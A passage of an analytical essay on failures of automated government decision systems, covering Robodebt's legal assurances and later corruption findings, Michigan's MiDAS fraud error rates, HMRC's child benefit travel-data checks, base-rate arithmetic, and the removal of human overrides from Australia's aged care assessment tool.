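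Campbell's successor, Renée Leon, asked Musolino in May 2018 whether the department was confident that the scheme was lawful. Musolino said it was. Asked why, Musolino claimed that a long-standing principle allowed a decision-maker to rely on the best evidence available at the time. No such principle exists. The closest is that an official ordinarily has no duty to seek more evidence, which might justify refusing an application but cannot justify cutting a benefit without proof. Musolino had taken the argument from the department's specialist lawyers, who had used it repeatedly against critics. Leon, herself an experienced government lawyer, did not spot the mistake either.

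Officials also took comfort from the belief that the department had always averaged income as a last resort, but long practice was a poor guide. The agency later sampled cases from 2003 to 2020 and found 714 income calculations that had used apportionment, a closely related method. In 457 of them, the file already held enough evidence to calculate the income properly.

A reviewer can recognise this sort of reassurance because it sounds confident but cites no section of an Act, court decision or dated legal advice. The royal commission wanted government lawyers trained to cite such authorities, which would have made it easier for Leon to check what she heard.

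In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits arm of the Dutch tax administration, completed a memo on its treatment of parents who had used a childcare agency it suspected of fraud. The memo concluded that the administration had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Parliament did not see the memo until late 2020, after the government had begun to compensate those parents. In December 2024 Palmen became the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation for affected parents.

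Nobody had narrowed the question Palmen was asked or left her answer in draft. After a memo like hers, a reviewer should look for a written reply in which somebody with authority accepts the advice or explains why it is wrong. If there is none, the reviewer should ask the recipients for one.

### What Operation Myrtleford found

In a sealed chapter of its July 2023 report, the royal commission named the six people it was referring to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in 2024 to take no action. The anti-corruption commission's inspector then found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision. The anti-corruption commission opened an investigation in April 2025, heard 39 witnesses in private, including all six people referred, and published its findings in March 2026.

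| Person and role | Royal commission | National Anti-Corruption Commission | Main reason for the later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, manager, Human Services | Misled Cabinet's budget committee | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services | He knew averaging remained central, but colleagues may have convinced him that it needed no new law |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct, on narrower grounds | She probably held back the 2014 advice and approved a reply she knew to be misleading |
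| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt | She had pieced events together from incomplete files, and investigators were not persuaded that she knew the reply was wrong |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | Not corrupt | She had recommended a legal review, and she believed the principle she cited |
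| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Misled the committee, stopped the legal advice and stopped the PwC report | Not corrupt | She had delegated the scheme and may have missed the new wording; Golightly probably made the other two decisions |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Allowed Cabinet to be misled | Not corrupt | He had 51 proposals to present and relied on his department's assurances |

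The two inquiries mostly agree about the documents but disagree about what people were thinking. The royal commission considered it implausible that someone as senior as Campbell had not noticed the legal warning disappear. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered it quite possible, because she was handling dozens of proposals and concentrating on costs. It also made the good point that the head of Social Services, whose department was responsible for the legal question, had missed the same change, and nobody had accused him of lying.

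Its argument about motive is weaker. It said that a senior official with an unblemished record was unlikely to risk a serious crime to please a minister, especially when somebody would probably soon discover that the scheme was unlawful. But it found that Withnell, who also had a long and distinguished career, had lied, and it took years for anyone to discover that the scheme was unlawful.

Of the four people the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared, Morrison had relied on his department, Campbell on Golightly and Social Services, Musolino on her specialist lawyers and Halbert on old files. Morrison welcomed the outcome and said, in a statement quoted by AAP, that the advice and warranties departments gave to ministers "were wrong". If the findings are right, it took very little dishonesty to get an unlawful scheme through Cabinet, because everyone further up assumed someone else had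 checked the law. The anti-corruption commission still agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms of serious maladministration, which it distinguished from corruption.

The public service's own inquiry could find officials at fault for carelessness as well as dishonesty, because the service's code of conduct requires care and diligence. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the code 97 times. It named two, Campbell and Leon, both former heads of Human Services. Leon rejected the findings against her and said she had acted to end the scheme. Campbell's breaches included failing to seek legal advice. Because an official can breach the code without being dishonest, these findings are consistent with her being cleared of corruption in 2026. The day after the corruption findings came out, the attorney-general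 told parliament that every investigation stemming from the royal commission was now complete, Canberra Daily reported.

### Penalties after retirement

Withnell misled his colleagues in February 2015, and the finding against him came eleven years later. The finding against Wilson took nine years. Both had retired by then, and neither will be prosecuted, because some of the most important admissions came in compulsory testimony that a criminal court could not use against them. The public service inquiry was quicker, but penalties such as fines and demotions could apply only to people still working in the public service.

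Such a distant penalty is unlikely to have outweighed the pressure in 2015. Golightly probably demanded a solution from Withnell on 26 February, and Withnell gave the false assurance the next day. He testified that he was exhausted by her constant interference, and the investigators concluded that he had given up insisting on integrity "in favour of a quieter life". Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the size of the punishment, and an official in 2015 had little reason to expect that a later government would hold a royal commission into a budget measure.

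The threat of punishment may be stronger now. The anti-corruption body opened only in 2023, so it could not have deterred anyone who worked on the original proposal. Future officials will also know that emails can resurface a decade later, though they may respond by writing fewer of them. If only deliberate deceit is punished, senior officials are safest when they don't ask for advice, because they cannot lie about advice they never asked to see. A duty to ask would close that gap, especially if officials who breached it faced consequences within months.

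### Which remedies would have worked

Rules that apply before a decision look more promising than penalties afterwards. Recommendation 15.1 of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would require every budget proposal to state whether the law must change before the government can lawfully carry it out. The government accepted the recommendation, and officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission in February 2026 that the requirement was in force.

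On its own, the rule would probably not have stopped Robodebt, whose checklist already stated that no legislation was needed. The new statement is clearer because it separates whether the law must change from whether the government needs a law to authorise the spending, but a sponsor can still give the wrong answer. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) also allows for proposals where it has not been possible to determine whether the law must change. That is better than false certainty, since ministers would at least see the doubt. There is no public example of the statement stopping a measure that its sponsor wanted, although Cabinet secrecy could hide one.

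Attaching the legal advice would have been much more effective. Ministers who read the November 2014 advice beside the Robodebt checklist would have seen the contradiction. The government accepted this recommendation only in principle, arguing that short summaries help ministers more than full legal advice. That argument has some merit, given 51 proposals from one portfolio. But a summary gives the proposing department another chance to leave out the problem, and the assurance that the way income was assessed would not change was itself a kind of summary. Ministers could receive a summary with the full advice attached.

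The government fully accepted a related rule, under which a proposal that has had legal advice must state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed and agreed with it. A false claim would be risky because the Government Solicitor could contradict it. The rule does not help when a sponsor avoids asking for advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission described a stricter version that would cover this case, in which an independent lawyer must certify in writing that a measure of this kind is lawful before ministers consider it. Neither version has yet been publicly tested against a determined sponsor.

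The royal commission also proposed that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why not. For the Clayton Utz draft, the deadline would have fallen around November 2018, a year before averaging stopped. A sponsor could still leave the advice unfinished, but someone would have to record a reason that an auditor could read later. The rule covers only legal advice, so it would not have applied to the PwC report. By February 2026 the government had carried out most of the recommendations on legal practice, but there is no public sign that a department has yet had to follow this one against its wishes.

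During Robodebt, there was a way to raise legal concerns outside the sponsoring department, but it failed. Agencies must report significant legal issues to the Office of Legal Services Coordination, part of the Attorney-General's Department. In 2017 the office settled for monitoring media coverage of the scheme instead of requiring a report, and it did not return to the matter for more than two years. The royal commission found that Musolino had assured the office that there was nothing to report. A later investigation could not establish what she had said, or whether the conversation had happened, because neither side had kept a note. The royal commission recommended that both sides keep records, which will help investigators but still leaves the office dependent on what a department tells it.

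An agency's chief lawyer could have a small budget to order outside advice without anyone's consent, a simpler change that is not among the commission's 57 recommendations. In January 2017, this would have let Musolino send her seven questions to the Government Solicitor regardless of Golightly's view. Some lawyers would hesitate to use the power against the people who decide their promotions. The commission's proposal to put the Government Solicitor on the panel that appoints chief counsel might make them slightly more willing to use it.

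Whistleblower protection has come closer to a real test, and the results are discouraging. Australia's law protecting public servants who report wrongdoing was in force throughout Robodebt. Richard Boyle, a tax office employee, spoke publicly in 2018 about the office's aggressive debt collection. Prosecutors charged him over how he had gathered his evidence, and the courts held that the law protected the disclosure but not the preparation for it. He pleaded guilty in 2025 and avoided a recorded conviction. The government strengthened the law in July 2023 and promised a second round of reform.

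Better protection would still not have solved the problem Taylor and Palmen faced, because both told people who had the power to act, and those people carried on. An agency could be required to answer, within a month, any written warning that a system is unlawful or is producing false debts. A named official would sign the answer and send a copy to the auditor-general. Managers would have to deal with some mistaken complaints, but a month is long enough to check a sample of the debts.

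## Testing for error before launch

An agency can also check a sample of cases before it sends anyone a demand. The check has to count both false positives, who are people the system wrongly flags, and false negatives, who are people who owe money or have committed fraud but whom the system misses. Adjusting a system to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other, so the agency needs both figures to judge the system.

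The agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS treated an unanswered letter as a confirmed case, so their figures left out many false positives. The Dutch tax administration's risk model was trained on past files, so testing it against similar files would have shown only how well it agreed with officials' harsh decisions, not whether the parents had done anything wrong.

### Income averaging on paper

One made-up case is enough to expose the flaw in Robodebt. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, earning nothing. The tax office records $26,000 for the year, which Robodebt averages to $1,000 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, the agency ignores the first $150 earned each fortnight and cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar. An income of $1,000 therefore reduces the benefit by half of $850,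 or $425. She was entitled to the full benefit in all 13 fortnights, but averaging produces an apparent overpayment of $425 for each one and a false debt of $5,525.

A man who earned $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, claimed benefit for the last 13 and reported no income really would owe $5,525. His tax record is the same as hers, so checking the tax data more carefully could not have told the two cases apart.

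Averaging can also miss real debts. A person who is on benefit all year and hides earnings of $300 every second fortnight owes $75 for each of those fortnights, or $975 for the year. Averaging spreads the earnings to $150 a fortnight, which doesn't reduce the benefit, so it finds no debt.

The method works when earnings are steady, but Clarke and colleagues point out that most Australian benefit recipients who work have earnings that vary a great deal over the year. The department could have measured the error rate by applying the method to old files that contained payslips and counting how often its result differed from the one based on the payslips.

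### Looking for something rare

Even a method without this flaw will flag mostly innocent people if few people are guilty. Suppose a million people claim a benefit and 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, commit fraud. A test that catches 90 per cent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else will flag 9,000 guilty people and 49,500 innocent ones. Only about 15 per cent of the people flagged are guilty.

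The supplier could truthfully advertise this test as 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies 949,500 of the million people correctly, but a test that never flagged anyone would be 99 per cent accurate. The test would look even better in a trial on 1,000 known fraudsters and 1,000 honest claimants. It would flag 900 of the fraudsters and 50 of the honest claimants, so 95 per cent of its flags would be right. The test is no worse after launch, but a smaller share of its flags are right because fraudsters make up 1 per cent of the people it is used on instead of half.

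Catching more of the fraudsters would barely raise the share of flagged people who are guilty, which would reach only 17 per cent if the test caught them all. To make even half the flags right, the agency would have to cut the share of innocent people flagged from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. A less accurate test can still be useful for deciding whose file to open, as long as nobody loses money until someone has checked their file.

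### How often MiDAS was wrong

MiDAS had to determine intent, which is harder to establish than income, because Michigan law defines fraud as an intentional misrepresentation. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains how the system did this. Its questionnaire asked whether claimants had intentionally given false information and offered a list of reasons for believing they were entitled to benefits. MiDAS issued a finding of fraud if they chose "I needed the money" or said that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them, even if they denied any intention to deceive. It also issued one if they failed to reply in time. The agency kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier ones had been returned.

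A consultancy on the project had recommended automation partly to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". That reluctance may have been the agency's closest thing to a check on false positives.

A 2016 review by the agency and the US Department of Labor produced the 93 per cent error rate and reversed 20,965 fraud findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged by the count then in use, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. It covered cases that the computer had decided alone, so they were not a random sample. Many sources, including the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), have since quoted 93 per cent as the error rate of the whole system.

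The agency then re-examined the remaining cases, including those in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, which cover every fraud penalty between October 2013 and August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed.

| Cases re-examined | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
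|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, final count (2017) | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator (2017) | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases in the final count | 62,784 | about 70% |

The last figure combines the two groups above it, weighted by size, and is the best single measure of MiDAS's error rate. It leaves out 4,955 cases that had gone through appeals.

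A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. In many others it lacked evidence. By May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 of the findings in which staff had been involved. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of those reversals to the practice of spreading a claimant's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks. The Department of Labor had disallowed this, and the agency dropped such cases unless the employer could supply weekly figures. In another 15 per cent, staff reached the claimant and learned something new. The agency therefore could not defend 70 per cent of the fraud findings, a terrible result for a system that penalised people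 so heavily, but the share of people who owed nothing was lower.

A small test would have shown this. If staff had phoned the claimant and the employer in 100 randomly chosen cases, and 70 of the fraud findings had proved wrong, the agency would have known that the true error rate was probably between 61 and 79 per cent. The reviews could not show how much fraud MiDAS missed, because staff re-examined only cases in which it had made a fraud finding.

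### A good pilot of a different process

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. They must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In 2024 it ran a fairly good pilot, sending the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants to compare with airline passenger records. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) reports that the Home Office identified 4,262 people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Experienced HMRC staff looked them up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, and dropped 527 who still appeared to have a job in the UK, plus another 79 for other reasons. They stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for proof of residence. HMRC concluded that 61 per cent of the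 3,656 were ineligible.

HMRC used these results to forecast gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of £14 for each pound spent. The Treasury relied on interim results when it agreed, in the autumn 2024 budget, to fund a wider launch.

HMRC launched a different process in August 2025. The experienced staff were not available in time, and HMRC considered the payroll check too difficult for their temporary replacements, so a workshop of working-level officials moved the check to the end. The letter to people who had travelled to most European countries grew to 14 pages and 73 questions, and nobody tested it. The travel records now went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the launch. No senior official was in charge of approving such changes. A cross-government board had approved the wider use of the data in July, but HMRC never told the board about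 the changes, which it regarded as internal.

By October HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 families. The records showed planned departures, so a family that had cancelled a holiday could appear to have emigrated. They covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry seemed never to have returned. People in Northern Ireland who came home through the Republic of Ireland also seemed not to have returned. HMRC stopped opening cases at the end of October and ran a simpler check on those it had already opened, using payroll information it had held all along. By mid-November this had restored payments to 5,327 families.

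HMRC took most of a year to establish a reliable error rate. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported an early count of about 17,000 families with payments restored. In March 2026 HMRC told Parliament that it had mistakenly included cases it never opened, and it cut the number of eligible families to 13,700, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In a September letter, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), gave the latest figures of about 14,400 eligible families, 9,300 ineligible ones and 100 cases still open. About 61 per cent of the families who lost their payments had been entitled to them, compared with 39 per cent in the pilot.

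Interim rates were misleading even after the correction. In November 2025 only 8 per cent of closed cases had been found ineligible, because HMRC could clear a family in one phone call but took months to conclude that another had left the country. Critics who quoted the early figures made the scheme look much worse than it was.

Dropping the payroll check explains only part of the deterioration. Without the 5,327 families whom the late check cleared, about 49 per cent of the flags would still have been wrong. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably let some ineligible families through. The longer period of travel records may also have contributed. Some flags counted as correct may also have been wrong, because both the pilot and the launch cut off people who did not reply, and the National Audit Office's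 table of outcomes does not separate them from people who were shown to have left. The pilot's 61 per cent "success" rate may therefore include people who simply did not reply.

A pilot's error rate applies only to the process that the agency piloted. Australia made a similar mistake when it put the final version of an algorithm for assessing older people's care needs into use without testing it. HMRC's forecast was still based on the old process, and the launch saved about £60 million in its first year instead of the expected £128 million. Marks now expects the total to fall short of the amount in the 2024 budget. One proposal for narrowing the gap is to look further back for people who have left. Missed targets led to wider searches in Australia too, although HMRC is at least proposing safeguards, including one against investigating the same family twice for the same absence.

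### Who should pay for the proof

Robodebt made people "prosecute their innocence", in the words of Clarke and colleagues. This was unfair and also removed the department's incentive to improve its method.

Suppose each of the 9,000 guilty people in the base-rate example owes $2,000, and establishing the facts of a case costs $300. Checking all 58,500 flagged people costs about $17.6 million, and the agency can recover at most $18 million, so it has a strong reason to build a better test before it starts. Now suppose it sends out demands and leaves people to disprove them. If one in five innocent people fails to reply and ends up paying $2,000, the agency collects $19.8 million from people who owe nothing, which is more than the 9,000 guilty people owe in total. A less accurate test that flagged more innocent people would bring in even more.

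Michigan had similar incentives. Michigan Public reported that the fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from a little over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016, and that legislators had just taken US$10 million from it to help balance the state budget. When the agency finally had to justify its findings, its reviewers overturned every finding based only on a claimant's failure to reply.

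The agency often has better access to the evidence. HMRC could look up a payroll record in minutes, while a parent had to collect bank statements and a doctor's letter.

There is a reasonable case for asking claimants first, because they know where they live and can find a return ticket more easily than the state can investigate. Someone who has emigrated may also never answer, and an agency that could not act without a reply would have to keep paying. HMRC's relaunched process handles this fairly well. Since March 2026 its staff have checked payroll records first and then given the family a month to reply while payments continue. HMRC suspends payments only if the family does not reply, and waits another month before making a decision. The restored payroll check does not cover people who are self-employed or living on benefits, who make up a majority of the cases according to The Detail's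 *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

HMRC had closed roughly 650 cases under the new process by late July, and almost half of the claimants were ineligible. About half of the flags are therefore still wrong, but most of the wrongly flagged families now have to fill in a form instead of losing their income. That is acceptable for a question about residence but would not be for an accusation of fraud, because a person's failure to reply is no evidence of what they intended.

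### Paying too fast

American states made the opposite mistake during the pandemic. They faced a record number of unemployment claims, Congress had created new emergency programmes, and laid-off workers needed the money at once. Under that pressure, states paid many claims that slower checks might have stopped. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates fraud at between US$100 billion and US$135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11 to 15 per cent of all unemployment benefits paid. By May 2023 states had recovered US$1.2 billion of it, around 1 per cent.

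GAO's staff reviewed a sample of payments, matched them against other federal databases and used statistical models to estimate total fraud. The Department of Labor objected to the sampling and said the result was probably too high, but it did not dispute that fraud was rampant at the start of the pandemic, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The department's figure for likely fraud, about US$2.2 billion in 2022, left out the four emergency programmes, as GAO's *More Fraud Has Been Found in Federal COVID Funding* explains. Any estimate based on signs of fraud will include some honest people with odd paperwork, so the department may be right that GAO's is too high. But even half of GAO's lower figure would be several times what Robodebt, the Dutch affair and MiDAS together cost their governments.

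The cost of pandemic fraud was spread over all taxpayers, while a false accusation could ruin one household. This is a good reason to tolerate some fraud in order to avoid false accusations, and to tolerate more in an emergency in order to pay people on time. It doesn't justify leaving the fraud unmeasured. Very little of the stolen money was recovered, which shows that an agency can't rely on paying first and checking later when organised criminals are among the claimants.

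A flag is also more likely to be correct during a fraud wave. If 13 per cent of claimants were fraudulent instead of 1 per cent, the test in the base-rate example would flag 117,000 guilty people and 43,500 innocent ones, so about 73 per cent of its flags would be correct. An agency that tested its system in a quiet year would badly underestimate its value in a year like 2020, and could just as easily make the reverse mistake.

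### What the test should report

For the base-rate example, a useful report would contain at least these figures.

| Figure | Value in the example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged people who are innocent | 85% | Investigate a random sample of people the system flags |
| Share of innocent people who get flagged | 5% | Compare the estimated number of wrong flags with the number of innocent claimants |
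| Share of guilty people missed | 10% | Investigate a random sample of people the system does not flag |

An agency can estimate the share of flagged people who are wrongly flagged to within about five percentage points by checking a random sample of 400 of them. Estimating how much fraud the system misses takes far more checks. Only about one in 940 unflagged people is a fraudster, so checking 1,000 of them would find roughly one. Testing the system on old, proven frauds takes less work, but it can't show whether the system would detect kinds of fraud that nobody has caught before. An agency without the resources for a proper estimate should state that it doesn't know how much fraud the system misses.

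People who do not reply need their own category, because counting them as guilty overstates the system's accuracy and counting them as innocent understates it. Staff can follow up with a sample of them by phone or through an employer and use the results to estimate the rest.

Small groups need separate samples too. HMRC opened cases against 826 families in Northern Ireland, and 744, or 90 per cent, were eligible. The 826 families made up 3 or 4 per cent of the total, so a sample of 400 would have included about 14 of them, too few to estimate their error rate reliably.

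The report should also measure how many days a wrongly flagged person goes without money and how many hours they spend on forms. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited for their payments to resume. The length of that wait matters as much as the error rate, because HMRC's later decision to keep paying during an inquiry helped wrongly flagged families more than a few points of extra accuracy would have.

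Finally, the agency has to test the process it will actually run, with the same staff, letters and deadlines, and wait for the results. The natural way to do this is a live pilot on a limited number of people, such as the one Amsterdam ran for a welfare fraud model. HMRC nearly ran a second pilot without intending to. It opened only about 2,000 cases in the first seven weeks of its 2025 launch, and with the new process those would have been ample for a test. But it began opening cases faster in mid-September, when nearly nine in ten of those were still undecided, and by late October it was opening more than 5,000 a week.

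## Keeping a person who can change the result

An agency can learn from a pilot that its system will be wrong about one person in ten, but not which person. An official who has visited that person at home may well know that the result is wrong. An override is a human decision-maker's power to replace the system's result, and politicians often promise one when people object to automation. Since November 2025, Australia has set funding for older people's home care almost entirely without an override.

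### The Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services that help older people keep living at home. A trained assessor questions the person, usually face to face but by phone in about a quarter of cases, and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels, and another determines how urgent the case is. An official called an assessment delegate then signs the decision. Neither the assessor nor the delegate may change the level. When a senator asked in April 2026 what the delegate was for, a health department official said the delegate confirms that the answers describe the person accurately, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

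The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says the tool uses only fixed rules, not AI. The rules consider what a person can do, how well the person's needs are already met, and "compounding factors" that make a case harder. Regression equations handle the compounding factors. In an internal email from October 2025, included in the department's *Dot points on override* (2026), an official noted that the published rules left out those equations. The official also wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a black box. The department published information about the algorithm almost a year later.

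Much of what an assessor learns is left out of the formula. According to the aged care researcher Kathy Eagar, as reported in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* (Weisenberger, 2026), only about a fifth of the tool's 622 questions affect the result. The assessor's free-text notes don't affect it. Eagar told a Senate inquiry that a one-point difference in the functional score could separate Level 5, worth about A$41,000, from Level 8, worth about A$80,000. A single point should not nearly double someone's funding, even though any system with funding levels needs cut-offs.

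In *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, Rintoul reports Senator David Pocock's account of the kind of case an algorithm can get wrong. A man with very poor sight could still find his toilet because he knew the layout of his house, so the algorithm counted him as mobile and continent and put him on level two, even though he could not see which medicines he was taking. Pocock said any experienced clinician would have chosen level four. The man's daughter moved in with him and used up her long service leave while he waited for a new assessment.

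### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could replace the algorithm's result when the department first tried the tool, in a small 2022 trial overseen by Flinders University. They interviewed actors playing older people. A three-month national trial the following year collected 22,002 real assessments.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the national trial, but not the model the department was building from it. The firm understood that further testing would help decide how much of the final say a human kept. In its report, it advised running such a system for a while before using it to determine anyone's funding, and said it had not examined whether the system could work without a human decision-maker.

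Officials told the Senate that the government made that decision in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, but they could not say when ministers had first heard about using an algorithm. The department kept changing the algorithm afterwards, drawing on more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, so the government had ruled out human correction before the final algorithm existed. In June 2026 the department's secretary, Blair Comley, could not confirm that independent clinicians had ever validated the final version. He argued that checking each step of the design was an alternative to evaluating the final algorithm.

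Assessors seem to have been among the last to learn that the department would limit their power to override the tool. HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, found that a guide from May 2025, a year after the budget, still told them they could accept or adjust the tool's results. The software had buttons for doing so. On 31 October, the day before Support at Home began, the department released a new manual that limited overrides to short-term programmes and residential care. For ongoing home support, assessors had to accept the algorithm's level. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026).

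It is less clear what the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, knew. A Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that released emails show the department warning him three days before the launch that assessors would have no override, but it does not reproduce the emails. The partly blacked-out emails in *Dot points on override* show officials working out the limits among themselves during October. They make the claim plausible but do not contain the warning, so it remains unconfirmed. In March 2026, Rae attributed the suggestion that an override had been removed to a "misunderstanding" (HelloCare, 2026), which is hard to defend if he did receive the warning.

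### The department's case

The department had a serious reason to distrust discretion. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told senators that the old system gave people with similar clinical needs very different amounts of help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions they approved as many as 60 per cent at that level. He said some people got more than they needed, which contributed to A$4 billion in unspent funds. Because aged care money is limited, an overgenerous assessor in one town can lengthen the wait for someone in another.

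A formula also has an advantage over a single assessor. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* says the tool's designers used experts' scores of how much support people would need, based on their assessments. Pooling many judgements should cancel out some of each expert's quirks. However, the article adds that the tool combines 11 clinical tests, each with its own errors, and that no studies show how well its results predict the care people go on to need.

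Pugh's figures are a good reason to reduce variation, but not to ban overrides. Part of the gap between regions could reflect real differences in need, and money can go unspent because people cannot find a carer. More importantly, a system can be consistent and still be wrong. If the formula misses the effects of blindness, it will treat blind people badly in every region.

Rae denied that the government had adopted the tool to save money. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), he pointed out that spending on aged care had risen by more than 40 per cent since his party took office. No public document records a saving from removing the override. Still, the government made the decision while preparing a budget, and assessors who can raise a person's funding make spending harder to predict. A government can have a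 budgetary reason to remove an override even when it is spending more overall.

### Nearly a thousand requests

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that by early June 2026, about seven months after the launch, people had asked the department to review 989 decisions made under the new system. Under the old system there were 170 requests in the whole of 2024–25, so the monthly rate had risen roughly tenfold. Part of that increase may be due to people being unfamiliar with the programme, and under the old system an assessor could have settled some disputes without a formal review.

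By June, the department had finalised 606 of the requests. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, so 59 per cent of the requests it had clearly decided one way or the other ended in a change. Another 215 people withdrew, and 102 requests had no legal standing. (Liao's article does not account for the other 65.) Critics still quote a figure from April, when only 24 of 181 completed reviews, or 13 per cent, had produced a different decision.

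But this is not the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace, fewer than one in a hundred led to a request. Some of the people who didn't ask were presumably satisfied. Others may have been too ill or confused to write to the department within the 28 days allowed.

The government responded in June by announcing a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to account for how fast they were deteriorating. It also ordered a three-month review of how the tool sets priorities, but human oversight was outside the review's scope (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). It later added an escalation pathway for complex cases, in which assessors can change the information they enter but the algorithm still sets the funding.

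Opposition parties and Pocock pushed a bill through the Senate in mid-2026 to restore the override. The bill would let assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Decision notices would explain how the tool had been used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a backdated reassessment. Assessors could only raise a person's assessed needs or priority, so their mistakes could only add to spending, which partly explains why a government worried about its budget would oppose the bill.

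Labor, the governing party, voted against the bill and has enough votes to block it in the House of Representatives. Brown reported in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that, around the time of the vote, Rae promised people could have decisions reviewed in extenuating circumstances. As of early December 2026, the bill has not become law and the new review route has not opened. The government expects the route to open in January 2027.

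### What the Ombudsman established

The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman also found that the department had failed to comply with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations on automation.

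The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, did not accept that banning overrides had made the system trustworthy, and wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent." He recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute a different decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to its escalation pathway.

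His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right or measure how often people received wrong ones. Other published figures do not settle these questions either. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has supplied more than 150 examples of incorrect results. These can show that the tool makes serious mistakes but not how often, and providers earn more when clients have more funding. The department has no better evidence that the tool is accurate, since its 2023 trials, as Anderson pointed out, used an earlier version.

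In an interim report in November, a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm. The committee concluded that flawed scoring was causing severe delays and pushing people into hospital or residential care too early, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Yesil, a doctor, adds that an override would not repair the algorithm. A separate independent review of how the tool sets funding and priorities is due to report in the first half of 2027. That review would be far more useful if it had clinicians reassess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's result.

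### How well people correct algorithms

Restoring the override would help only if assessors used it well, and research on people who oversee algorithms gives some reason to doubt that they would. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight expected of them, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and add biases of their own.

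According to Green, requiring human oversight can make things worse by legitimizing systems that an agency should not be using. The agency can answer objections by pointing to the person who checks the results, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

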